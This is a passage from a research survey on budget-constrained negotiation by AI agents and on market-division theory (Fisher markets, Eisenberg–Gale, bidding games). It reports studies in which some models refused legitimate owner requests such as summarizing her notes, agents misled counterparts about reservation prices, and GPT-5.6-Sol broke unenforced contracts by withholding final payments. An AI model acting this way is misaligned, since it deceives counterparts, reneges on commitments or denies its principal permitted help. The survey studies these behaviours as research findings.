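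A critical violation is a price outside the permitted range, a breach of the agent's own reservation price or an invalid action. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, committed none. The highest rates were 2.06% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 1.50% for Grok 4.20 and 1.33% for GLM-5.1. When no acceptable price existed, only Qwen3.6-Plus reached an agreement, once in 600 negotiations. These results are much better than those of the 2025 models, although the simulated opponents may have been less persuasive than o3.

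An agent can also avoid violations by being too cautious. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, had no violations but closed only 52% of the possible deals. A simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer also had no violations, but it closed 99.9% of the possible deals and captured about twice as much of the surplus.

The reservation price in these negotiations was a number in the prompt. In a commercial version, the agents acted as merchants whose profit also depended on fulfilment costs, overheads and order size. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. Zhang and colleagues then let seven models carry their cash from one deal to the next while paying operating costs. Five stayed solvent in every session, but Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one session out of four and GPT-4o-mini in half. A limit on each payment might not prevent this, because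 a series of small bad deals can use up the cash without any payment exceeding the limit.

### Choosing a bundle within a budget

An agent that buys many goods at once has to add up their costs and decide which ones belong together. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested this with a procurement task that has no opponent. The agent gets a budget and a menu of equipment deals, some of which have minimum quantities or upfront fees. Each product has a hidden effectiveness score and belongs to one of k categories. If S1, S2, …, Sk are the total scores of the products bought in each category, the equipment supports

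(S1 · S2 · … · Sk)^(1/k)

workers. Products in the same category are substitutes, but the categories are complements, so a plan that leaves one category empty supports nobody. With two categories, scores of 4 and 4 support four workers, while 7 and 1 support about 2.6. Unspent money is worth nothing.

The agent has 100 attempts to learn which products work best. If a plan costs too much, the environment rejects it and notifies the agent, so overspending wastes an attempt but no money. The four reasoning models stayed within the budget more often than the other four, and when they did, they used more of it. Since there was no seller to pressure them, the models probably overspent because they miscalculated. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 99.6% of the maximum score at the hardest level, with 100 products in ten categories.

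### Revealing the limit

Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many readily revealed them when the seller asked. Sellers then aimed their offers at the disclosed budget, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models all paid more than the retail price in some deals when they had large budgets.

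In theory, a buyer can gain by appearing poorer than it is, but these agents did the opposite. A seller who does not know what the product is worth to the buyer may reasonably take a large budget as a sign that the buyer will pay more. If the seller did know, a budget above the agreed price would not matter.

A buyer with a small budget benefits from proving it, so keeping every budget secret is not the best policy. But if buyers with small budgets regularly prove them, sellers can infer that a buyer who stays silent has a larger budget.

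Agents are less open about their reservation prices. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that agents with better information tended to make misleading claims about these prices. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. Training a small model for profit made it even less honest. The contrast may be partly because these agents were defending their own offers, while the buyers in the other experiment were answering a direct question. Neither experiment tested whether a buyer with plenty of money would claim to be poor.

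Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, measured leaks more directly. Li works at Pine AI, a company whose agents negotiate bills by phone. The benchmark contains 75 scenarios in which an agent represents one person while talking to another. In one, the agent is selling a used car with an asking price of $15,000 and a secret minimum of $12,000. It can fail by naming the minimum, giving in to an ultimatum of $11,500 or saying that the owner is keen to sell.

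Nine of the 13 models mostly resisted such probing while still carrying out the owner's legitimate requests. In new scenarios, however, models in this group leaked a secret in 18% of conversations and a private limit in 9%. Three other models leaked in only 1% but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 82%, for example by refusing to summarize the owner's own notes for her. Li and Shi tried adding rules to the prompt and training small models to follow them. Both methods could reduce leaks, but not without increasing refusals.

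### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget, which it later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

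Purchases averaged about $58 per person, so the budget probably did not constrain most of them. Secrecy also mattered less than usual because everyone received the same amount. One agent looking for a bicycle announced publicly that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket". It still got a folding bike for $65 after the seller suggested $75.

Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether a stronger model gets better deals. It ran four copies of the market simultaneously, and only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, including the real one, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

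People closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These price differences are based on completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trading partners. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave those instructions.

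The participants did not seem to notice the gap. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. They also ranked the results of the four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This difference could be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. The participants may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

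An agent that overpays by $2.45 is still far below a $100 limit, so enforcing the budget better would not have closed this gap.

### Moving the limit out of the prompt

The most reliable protection against overspending is a payment system that rejects any transfer above the limit. The same system could reject any price worse than the owner's reservation price. The second check is easy for a single house but harder for complements, since the value of a pump depends on whether the agent can still afford a hose.

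A hard limit also does not help an agent plan its spending. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents an allowance of 5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, and a program stopped many of them when they ran out. Some did substantially better without the cut-off. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict how much more they would need to spend. Their ability to do this was only weakly correlated with general capability (about 0.35), and they often kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), three models spent more on 72 tasks with larger budgets, although cheap information was enough to solve every task.

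Those budgets covered computing and research, not payments to a seller, but a buyer that spends too much on the pump to afford the hose makes a similar mistake. Training may help agents avoid it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents rewarded for succeeding within a stated budget stayed within budget more often, even when the budgets differed from those in training.

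Formal offers also help because, if only a specific command can commit the agent, a careless sentence cannot create a contract, and a program can check every offer before the other side sees it. The agents in the experiment by Liang and Xu also wrote their reasoning in a private field, separate from their messages. But an agent can still type its budget into a message. Removing messages would prevent this. Doing so barely lowered the agreement rate in that experiment, but it would do more harm in a market like Project Deal, where sellers have to describe used goods.

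### When the limit is enforced but not secret

An owner can leave the budget out of the prompt and let a separate program approve or refuse each offer. The agent then has no figure to reveal, but the refusals must also stay private. Suppose Mohan has £55,000, and his agent accepts £65,000 and then £60,000, but the payment fails both times. Aruna now knows he has less than £60,000. She can lower the price in small steps until a payment succeeds, which gets her nearly his entire budget. A private check before the agent accepts, like the one in the procurement task, would avoid this.

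A buyer's offers can also reveal its budget. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller learns to bargain with three buyers whose budgets it cannot see. The training environment draws every buyer's first offer from the same range, 25% to 30% of the list price, so that these offers don't identify the richest buyer. Real buyers don't have this protection, and if a buyer's offers rise steadily and then stop, the seller can guess its limit. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 sellers got 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, and 67.7% when selling to copies of o3. A buyer can hide its limit better by conceding slowly or stopping early, but it will then miss some deals worth making.

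The owner has even less control over what the other side does with the information. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when agents from different organizations interact, some controls are beyond any single organization's reach. A company can cap its own agent's payments, but it cannot make a supplier's agent forget a budget it has inferred. A marketplace could ban sellers from keeping such records or hide buyers' identities between deals, but both sides would have to accept those rules.

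## Dividing bundles of goods when budgets act as claims

In the estate example, the heirs can spend their tokens only on items from the estate. The standard model of such a division is the Fisher market, which Irving Fisher introduced in 1891. Agents in this market buy at posted prices and never negotiate, yet they reach a weighted Nash solution, with their budgets as the weights.

### Prices that use up the goods and the tokens

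A Fisher market has a fixed supply of divisible private goods and a fixed budget for each agent. *Solving the Arctic Product-Mix Auction* (2026) defines a version in which an agent's utility is the total value of the goods it buys, as long as it stays within its budget, and unspent money is worth nothing. The market is in equilibrium if every agent has the best bundle it can afford at the current prices and every good sells out.

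Suppose two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, while agent 2 values each unit of A at 1 and each unit of B at 2. Splitting each good equally gives each agent a utility of 150. If agent 1 gets all of A and agent 2 gets all of B, each has a utility of 200.

Each agent has 50 tokens, and both goods are priced at 0.50, so one token buys two units of either good. Two units of A are worth 4 to agent 1, and two units of B are worth 2, so agent 1 spends all its tokens on A. Agent 2 spends all its tokens on B, and both goods sell out.

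The division depends only on the ratio of the budgets. If each agent had 500 tokens, both prices would rise to 5 and the division would stay the same. Prices would not rise this way if the tokens were money worth 1 per unit outside the market, because neither agent would pay 5 for a unit worth 2.

### When a larger budget changes nothing

If agent 1 has 60 tokens and agent 2 has 40, A costs 0.60 and B costs 0.40. Agent 1 still gets more for its tokens by buying A, so the agents specialize as before and each gets 200. Agent 1's extra tokens only raise the price of the good it was already getting. Agent 1 starts to buy B once its budget is more than twice agent 2's, because A would cost more than twice as much as B if the agents kept specializing.

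The equilibrium does change when the budgets are 75 and 25. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021), in *Matching Markets*, describe an algorithm that finds equilibrium prices by starting low and raising the prices of goods whose buyers still have money left. In this example, both prices rise to 0.25, where buying all of B takes agent 2's entire budget of 25 tokens. Agent 1 still has tokens left, so the price of A rises alone to 0.50. A then costs twice as much as B, and agent 1 is equally happy to buy either. The two prices then rise together, in a ratio of two to one, until the whole stock costs 100 tokens.

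The final prices are about 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Agent 2's tokens buy 75 units of B, for a utility of 150. Agent 1 gets all of A and the remaining 25 units of B, for a utility of 225. Agent 2 has only a quarter of the tokens but does as well as it would if the agents split each good equally.

### Why the market reaches a Nash solution

In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that one can find the equilibrium by solving a single optimization problem, now called the Eisenberg–Gale program. If the budgets are B1, B2 and so on, the program is to

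maximize B1·log(u1) + B2·log(u2) + …,

without handing out more of any good than there is. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of that agent's budget. The solution is therefore the weighted Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero.

To see why it is also a market equilibrium, consider giving agent i a little more of good j. If the agent values a unit of the good at v_ij, the sum rises by B_i·v_ij/u_i per unit. At the optimum, everyone who holds some of good j must have the same value of this expression, and nobody else can have a higher one, or moving some of the good would raise the sum. Call this common value the price p_j. For every good that agent i holds,

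v_ij/p_j = u_i/B_i,

and for all other goods v_ij/p_j is no larger. Each agent thus holds only goods that give it the most utility per token. Multiplying each price by the quantity the agent holds and adding up gives exactly B_i, so it also spends its entire budget.

With budgets of 75 and 25, for example, the expression for B is 75 × 1/225 for agent 1 and 25 × 2/150 for agent 2. Both equal 0.33, the price of B. For A, it is 0.67 for agent 1 and 0.17 for agent 2, so agent 2 holds none of A. Xu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium prices and utilities are unique when utilities are linear, as they are here.

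Unlike in the running example, using budgets as weights does not count an agent's money twice here, because tokens are useless outside the market and the disagreement point is zero whatever the budgets are. An agent also gains nothing by dividing its claim among several accounts. As Xu and colleagues point out, splitting a buyer into identical smaller buyers leaves their total allocation unchanged.

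### When both agents want the same bundle

Suppose that A and B are perfect complements, so that an agent's utility is the number of A–B pairs it has. There are 100 pairs, and the agents have 100 tokens between them, so a pair costs one token. With budgets of 75 and 25, the agents get 75 and 25 pairs. Goel, Hulett and Plaut (2018) note in *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* that the equilibria for such utilities are also the divisions that maximize the Nash product. The prices of A and B are no longer unique, because only the price of a pair matters.

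Shares can also follow budgets when the goods are not complements. If both agents have agent 1's values of 2 for A and 1 for B, they divide the total utility of 300 in proportion to their tokens.

| Budgets | Utilities with opposite favourites | Utilities with identical values | Number of pairs with perfect complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 200, 200 | 150, 150 | 50, 50 |
| 60, 40 | 200, 200 | 180, 120 | 60, 40 |
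| 75, 25 | 225, 150 | 225, 75 | 75, 25 |
| 90, 10 | 270, 60 | 270, 30 | 90, 10 |

Agents with perfect complements can also specialize if they need the goods in different proportions. Suppose agent 1 needs two units of A for each unit of B, and agent 2 needs one unit of A for every two of B. With equal budgets, each can assemble 33.3 sets. This split stays the same until one budget is more than twice the other, and at 75 to 25 the agents get 37.5 and 25 sets. A moderately richer agent gains less here than it would if both agents needed the goods in the same proportions, because its extra money mostly raises the price of the good it needs more of.

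The division also depends on how the seller prices the goods. Goel and colleagues study price curves, in which the cost of a good is not proportional to the quantity. They mention Israel's water tariff, under which each additional unit costs more than the last. If the cost of the A–B pairs rises with the square of the quantity, budgets of 75 and 25 buy about 63 and 37 pairs instead of 75 and 25. But agent 1 could undo this by splitting its tokens among three accounts of 25.

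### Equal incomes

Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes gives every agent the same number of tokens and divides the goods at the resulting market equilibrium. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) notes that the result maximizes the unweighted product of utilities. It is efficient, and no agent envies another, because each could have afforded any other agent's bundle. In the 100-unit example, each agent values its own bundle at 200 and the other's at 100.

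Equal budgets prevent envy, but they aren't always necessary. When the budgets are 75 and 25, agent 2 values agent 1's bundle and its own at 150 each, so it would envy agent 1 only if its own budget fell further. With perfect complements, any difference in budgets creates envy.

*Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (Kroer, Peysakhovich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Wharton business school allocates courses with a method of this kind. The website Spliddit uses a related method to divide household chores.

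These methods depend on the agents' reported preferences, and in a small market an agent can gain by lying. Suppose both agents have 50 tokens, and agent 1 falsely reports that a unit of A is worth only slightly more than half as much to it as a unit of B. The equilibrium price of A falls to about 0.33 and that of B rises to about 0.67. Agent 1 then buys all of A for 33 tokens and spends the rest on 25 units of B. Its true utility is about 225 and agent 2's is about 150, the same result as if agent 1's budget were three times agent 2's.

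To choose this lie, agent 1 has to know agent 2's values and expect agent 2 to report them honestly. The incentive to lie becomes small in large markets, as Kroer and colleagues note, but it is hard to remove entirely. According to Goel and colleagues, even in simple settings the only efficient rule that never rewards lying gives everything to a single agent.

### Agents who start with their own goods

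If the agents own the goods from the start, each can refuse to trade and keep what it has. In *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game*, Vazirani (2010) takes each agent's utility from its initial goods as the disagreement point and looks for the Nash solution. The game is named after the Arrow–Debreu market, in which agents sell their goods at market prices and use the proceeds to buy other goods.

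Suppose agent 1 owns 75 units of each good and agent 2 owns 25 of each. Their values are the original ones, 2 and 1 for agent 1 and 1 and 2 for agent 2. Without trade, their utilities are 225 and 75. In the Arrow–Debreu market, their holdings are worth 75% and 25% of the total at any prices, so they reach the same division as with 75 and 25 tokens. Their utilities are then 225 and 150, which means agent 2 gets the entire surplus from trade.

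The Nash solution divides the surplus between them. On the relevant part of the frontier, 2·u1 + u2 = 600, and the product (u1 − 225)(u2 − 75) is largest when u1 = 243.75 and u2 = 112.50. Agent 1 gets all of A and about 44 units of B, instead of 25 in the market. We would therefore expect agents who can bargain over the whole exchange to divide the goods differently from agents who accept market prices.

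Vazirani shows that this bargaining solution is also the equilibrium of a market in which budgets depend on prices. Agent i's budget is

m_i = 1 + c_i/g_i,

where c_i is its disagreement utility and g_i is the most utility it can buy with one unit of money. The fraction c_i/g_i is the cost of buying back what the agent could have had without a deal, and each agent gets 1 more than that. In the example, the budgets are 13 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. Agent 1 owned 75% of each good, but it has 81% of the money in this market.

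The solution exists only if some division makes every agent strictly better off. For example, if both agents valued A at 2 and B at 1, no trade could benefit both, and they would keep what they had.

The disagreement point can also represent a guaranteed minimum. Vazirani describes a wireless router that serves one user at a time and divides its time among users by the Eisenberg–Gale method. Some users got unacceptably slow connections, so engineers let users set a minimum rate. The result can differ greatly depending on whether this minimum is treated as a constraint or as a disagreement utility. In the original 100-unit market with budgets of 90 and 10, agent 2 gets 60. Adding a guarantee of 100 as a constraint raises this to exactly 100. If the guarantee is instead agent 2's disagreement utility and the budgets remain the weights, agent 2 gets 150, because it receives a share of the surplus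 on top of the guarantee.

### Goods that cannot be divided

With indivisible goods, there may be no equilibrium. Xu and colleagues give an example with one item and two buyers who both want it and have 1 token each. At a price of 1 or less, both can buy it, and at any higher price neither can.

A small difference in budgets solves this problem. If one buyer has 1.01 tokens, a price of 1.01 clears the market, but the other buyer gets nothing. In the divisible example, by contrast, one agent could have up to twice as much money as the other without getting more. For almost all combinations of budgets, an equilibrium exists with three indivisible goods, or with four goods and two buyers, but with five or more goods there may be none even when budgets are unequal.

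It can also be hard to tell whether an equilibrium exists. If two agents have equal budgets and value every item identically, an equilibrium exists only if they can split the items into two groups of equal total value. They can do this with items worth 3, 2 and 1, but not with items worth 3, 2 and 2. Checking whether such a split exists becomes computationally hard when there are many items.

Xu and colleagues review several compromises. Eric Budish proposed giving agents slightly unequal budgets and accepting a small mismatch between supply and demand. The limit on this mismatch does not depend on the number of agents, so the mismatch matters less in a large course-allocation system than in a division between two people. Another approach is to drop prices and choose the division of whole items that maximizes the product of utilities. When values are additive, this division is efficient,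 and removing a single item from the envied agent's bundle eliminates any envy.

If only some agents treat goods as complements, a different problem arises, because there may be no prices at which the market clears. Suppose a market has two empty stalls. A furniture dealer needs both and would pay up to £30 for the pair but nothing for one alone. A baker needs only one and would pay up to £20 for either. Both keep any money they do not spend. The dealer should get both stalls, since £30 is more than £20, but keeping the baker out requires a price of at least £20 per stall, and the dealer will not pay £40. If the baker takes one stall, nobody wants the other, so its price must be zero. The baker would then switch to the free stall unless the first were free too, in which case the dealer would take both.

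No prices clear this market. *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020) states more generally that when agents can transfer gains in money, a single agent who does not treat the goods as substitutes can prevent an equilibrium. With only two goods, an equilibrium would exist if both agents regarded them as complements. With more goods, according to *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (2024), agents need a consistent pattern of complements and substitutes, and even that does not always suffice.

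If the goods are divisible, mixed preferences are much less of a problem. Suppose that in the 100-unit market agent 1 wants only pairs and agent 2 is equally happy with any unit of A or B. With equal budgets, a price of 0.50 for each good clears the market, and each agent gets 50 units of A and 50 of B. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (2021) describes a broad class of utilities, including linear utilities and perfect complements, for which the Eisenberg–Gale program gives an equilibrium.

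### Bargaining with play money

Two agents can also divide indivisible goods without market prices. Meir, Kalai and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Bidding Games and Efficient Allocations*, propose a procedure in which both agents bid tokens on one item at a time, in a fixed order. The higher bidder pays its bid to the other agent and decides who gets the item. The agent that loses the bid therefore has more tokens to spend on the next item, though any tokens left after the last item are worthless.

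Suppose there is one unit each of A and B, with A first, and that the agents have their original values. Agent 1 has 70 tokens and agent 2 has 30. If agent 1 gets A for 20 tokens or less, it will still have at least half the tokens and can take B as well. Agent 2 would rather have A than nothing, so it bids 21. Agent 1 matches this bid and wins the tie, but it has only 49 tokens left, so agent 2 takes B and each agent gets its favourite. This remains the outcome until one agent has about three times as many tokens as the other, when the richer agent takes both items.

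The procedure also works for the dealer and the baker if they bid with tokens instead of money. The baker needs to win only once, so it gets a stall unless the dealer has about three quarters of the tokens, in which case the dealer gets both stalls.

Meir and colleagues prove that the procedure has an equilibrium with several useful properties, whatever value the agents place on each combination of items:

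- The division is efficient.
- An agent never does worse by starting with a larger share of the tokens.
- Every efficient division is the outcome for some pair of budgets.
- An agent with X% of the tokens likes its bundle at least as much as X% of all its possible bundles.

With equal budgets, each agent therefore does at least as well as in the median division. But the result need not be the Nash solution. Meir and colleagues model bargaining as a series of small steps towards the Pareto frontier, and in their model equal budgets lead to the equal-gains solution.

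These guarantees cover two agents who know each other's preferences. Other equilibria with higher bids and worse outcomes may exist, although an ascending auction for each item would rule them out. The agents also need enough tokens to make bids that differ only slightly, and the number required doubles with each additional item. For ten items, the proof assumes at least 4,096 tokens in total.

Finally, each round must offer only two options, such as giving an item to one agent or the other. Meir and colleagues construct a game with more options in which an agent's payoff drops from 7 to 1 when its share of the tokens rises from zero to 20%. With no tokens, the agent cannot interfere with a plan that is good for both agents. With 20%, it could win the first round and choose an outcome that suits it better, so the other agent must bid heavily to stop it and then has too few tokens left to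 carry out the original plan. Both agents end up worse off.

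## Whether language-model agents find the trades that benefit both sides

When Aruna and Mohan negotiate only a price, every price that both would accept is efficient, because one can gain only at the other's expense. Most real deals have more terms. Suppose Aruna wants to stay in the house for two more months, which is worth £3,000 to her and would cost Mohan £1,000. Mohan wants her furniture, which is worth £2,000 to him and £500 to her. If they agree on £60,000 and ignore both matters, they miss £3,500 in joint gains. If they include both terms at the same price, Aruna gains £2,500 and Mohan gains £1,000. Lowering the price by £750 would make these gains equal.

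The three standard rules divide the gains differently, but all of them predict that parties with different priorities will trade concessions until no joint gain is left.

Trading concessions can also help a buyer with a tight budget. If Mohan spends all his money on the house, he cannot pay cash for the furniture, but he can let Aruna stay longer in exchange for it.

### Measuring the gains that agents miss

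Because researchers give each agent a private table with the value of every term in most of these experiments, they can calculate what any deal is worth to both sides and compare it with the best deals available. The strictest measure is whether the deal is Pareto optimal. A less strict measure is the deal's distance from the nearest point on the Pareto frontier, usually with each side's payoff scaled from 0 (no deal) to 1 (its ideal deal).

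Another common measure is the share of the largest possible joint gain that a deal achieves. If the parties can move money freely between them, as in the house sale with enough cash, every efficient deal has the same joint gain. Otherwise, some efficient deals can have a smaller total than others. In the running example, spending everything on C is efficient and has a total utility of 2.67. The best plan for agent 1 that leaves agent 2 no worse off is also efficient, but its total utility is 2.4.

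The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which depends on how evenly the gains are divided as well as on their total. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, calculate 4·r1·r2, where r1 and r2 are the two sides' gains as fractions of the largest possible joint surplus. The result is 1 only if the agents realize the whole surplus and split it equally. A deal that realizes the whole surplus but splits it 90–10 scores 0.36, while one that realizes only 70% of the surplus but splits it equally scores 0.49.

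Private information can keep even rational bargainers from reaching the frontier, so falling short of it does not prove that agents are irrational. Researchers therefore also compare language models with people, simple programs or deals chosen at random.

### No closer to the frontier than a random deal

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents from two unnamed model families negotiate job offers and supply contracts. Each deal had five issues with five options each, which made 3,125 possible packages. Two of the issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading concessions. The agents wanted opposite things on a third issue and cared about it equally, wanted the same option on a fourth, and cared little about the fifth. They had a minimum acceptable score but no budget.

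In results from September 2026, the agents agreed in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, but only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. A package drawn at random from those both sides would accept is Pareto optimal 1.1% of the time and loses 24.1% on average. The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value, but no better at finding Pareto-optimal deals.

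In 76.6% of the deals, the agents also failed to choose the option that both sides wanted, although neither side would have had to give anything up for it. Picking at random from the acceptable packages would miss this option about as often. People often make the same mistake because they assume the other side must want the opposite of what they want.

Dishonesty was not the main problem, because agents lost 19.5% of the joint value even when told to describe their priorities truthfully. Agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, and the difference could be due to chance.

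### Efficient deals and even deals

Liu and colleagues created AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in which agents trade phones, meals, taxi rides and apartment leases. Each contract sets a price and other terms, such as delivery speed, return policy or lease length. Buyers have a maximum willingness to pay but no separate cash limit. Each model plays both buyer and seller, and every message includes a complete proposed contract.

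The agents rarely ran out of time, but they missed much of the available surplus. The five models tested averaged between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the largest possible joint surplus when they reached agreement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

Efficient agreements were often uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the frontier in 21.2% of its agreements, more often than any other model, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5%. But only about 8% of each model's agreements were both close to the frontier and reasonably even. Many of Claude's efficient deals strongly favoured one side. The standard for evenness was lenient, since a 72–28 split of the entire surplus would have met it.

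The benchmark's overall score combines the product of both sides' gains with a bonus for reaching a deal and a small discount for delay. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 42.3 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8. A deal that gives one side nothing can still earn up to 20 points, so these scores are not percentages of the surplus.

The average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. In those markets, Liu and colleagues compare each deal with the best deal any buyer and seller could have made. An agent can therefore lose points by choosing the wrong partner, even if it negotiates good terms.

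### Results closer to the frontier

Some models did much better in a business-school exercise. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model negotiate a job offer that covered salary, bonuses, start date, location, assignment and benefits. (A different team wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*.) Each of 13 models played 20 times, with up to six rounds of messages, and 23 pairs of MBA students negotiated the same offer. Both sides had private preferences and alternatives, but neither had a budget to spend.

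Zhu and colleagues also tested each agent with two added steps, one to track the negotiation and the other side's preferences, and one to plan each round. The table shows the average share of the largest possible joint gain for some of the models, counting only negotiations that ended in a verified deal.

| Negotiators | Standard agent | With tracking and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
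| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| MBA students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students even without the added steps. The steps made little difference to these three models but helped most of the weaker ones, and no model given the steps did significantly worse than the students. Zhu and colleagues had used the same exercise to screen out models that could not complete it, so the results do not represent language models in general.

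In a similar exercise, GPT-5 with the added steps negotiated against students who had just been coached in trading concessions. Over 40 sessions, the students averaged 53.8% of the joint gain, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a game with a real budget. A customer negotiates with a caterer over prices, weekly deliveries and the timing of payments. The customer keeps any unspent money at full value. The caterer has limited capital and private information about ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiated in all nine customer-caterer pairings, three times in each of six environments.

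These August 2026 results depended heavily on uncertainty. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When prices and deliveries were certain, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some pairings reached the frontier. But in one highly uncertain environment, only three of the nine pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. In 15.1% of all agreements, at least one agent would have been better off without a deal.

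A contract can limit the damage from uncertainty with a clause that, for example, reduces the next payment if a delivery falls short. Such clauses make better deals possible in theory, but the agents included them only when Sajja and colleagues prompted them to, and the contracts hardly improved.

A simple negotiating program did better than the language models, especially under high uncertainty. It starts with an ambitious target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and randomly changes the other side's last offer until the result meets the target. The comparison may overstate the program's advantage, because Sajja and colleagues compare its best contracts from many settings with the average of three runs for each pair of models.

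The value of these contracts depends on both sides keeping them, and the language models often did not. In a separate test with 180 prepared contracts and no enforcement, GPT-5.6-Sol played the customer against a program that complied as long as the customer did. The model broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. Telling the model not to defect, or to expect repeat business, made defection much rarer. These defections do not refute cooperative theory, because it assumes that agreements are enforceable.

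### Trading from a fixed stock

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, without sending messages, and could offer only chips they held. After nine proposals, each player received the increase in the value of their chips.

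The green chips work like cash, but the supply is limited. If one player values blue chips at $0.90 each and the other two value them at $0.20, the first should buy all 20 of the others' blue chips. At $0.30 each, this would cost $6, but the player has only $5 in green chips. The player would have to pay the rest in other colours, if the game has any and the others want them.

Qian and colleagues had 216 people play 144 games, then had groups of language models play from the same starting positions. They compared each group's total gain with the most it could have gained if all values were known and nobody ended up worse off. In games with three colours, people reached 59% of this maximum and GPT-4o reached 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42–45% across all versions of the game. A program written for the game did best, with 74–80%. It estimated the other players' values from their decisions, proposed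 the trade with the highest expected gain for itself and accepted any profitable offer.

People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and proposed trades that gained them little or cost them money. Generosity alone does not reduce the group's total, because one player's loss can be another's gain. But GPT-4o often committed its chips too early and could not make better trades later. An agent with a limited stock has to compare even a profitable trade with the others it could make.

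Both of these models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

Budgets also affect later opportunities in *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, June 2026), a benchmark based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Agents talk freely, trade resources and turn them into more valuable ones. Production often requires a particular combination of resources, so the inputs are complements. The agents also make sealed bids for colonies and technologies in a currency called Ships, and they cannot bid more Ships than they hold.

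GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash produced the most value when copies of the same model played together, and GPT-4o-mini was much less successful. Feng and colleagues also ran 20 games between different models. They ranked the models by the value of each model's final holdings. This ranking does not show how close the groups came to the frontier.

Some agents seemed to overvalue Ships. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave three units of a resource, with a combined listed value of 3, for a Ship listed at 1. Feng and colleagues treat such trades as valuation errors, but an agent that needs one more Ship to win a valuable technology may reasonably give more than the Ship's listed value.

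In another failure, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted, and it accepted the first reasonable offer without asking for more. The agent probably gained less than it could have. The total gain may also have been smaller, if another buyer could have made better use of the token.

### Knowing what the other side wants

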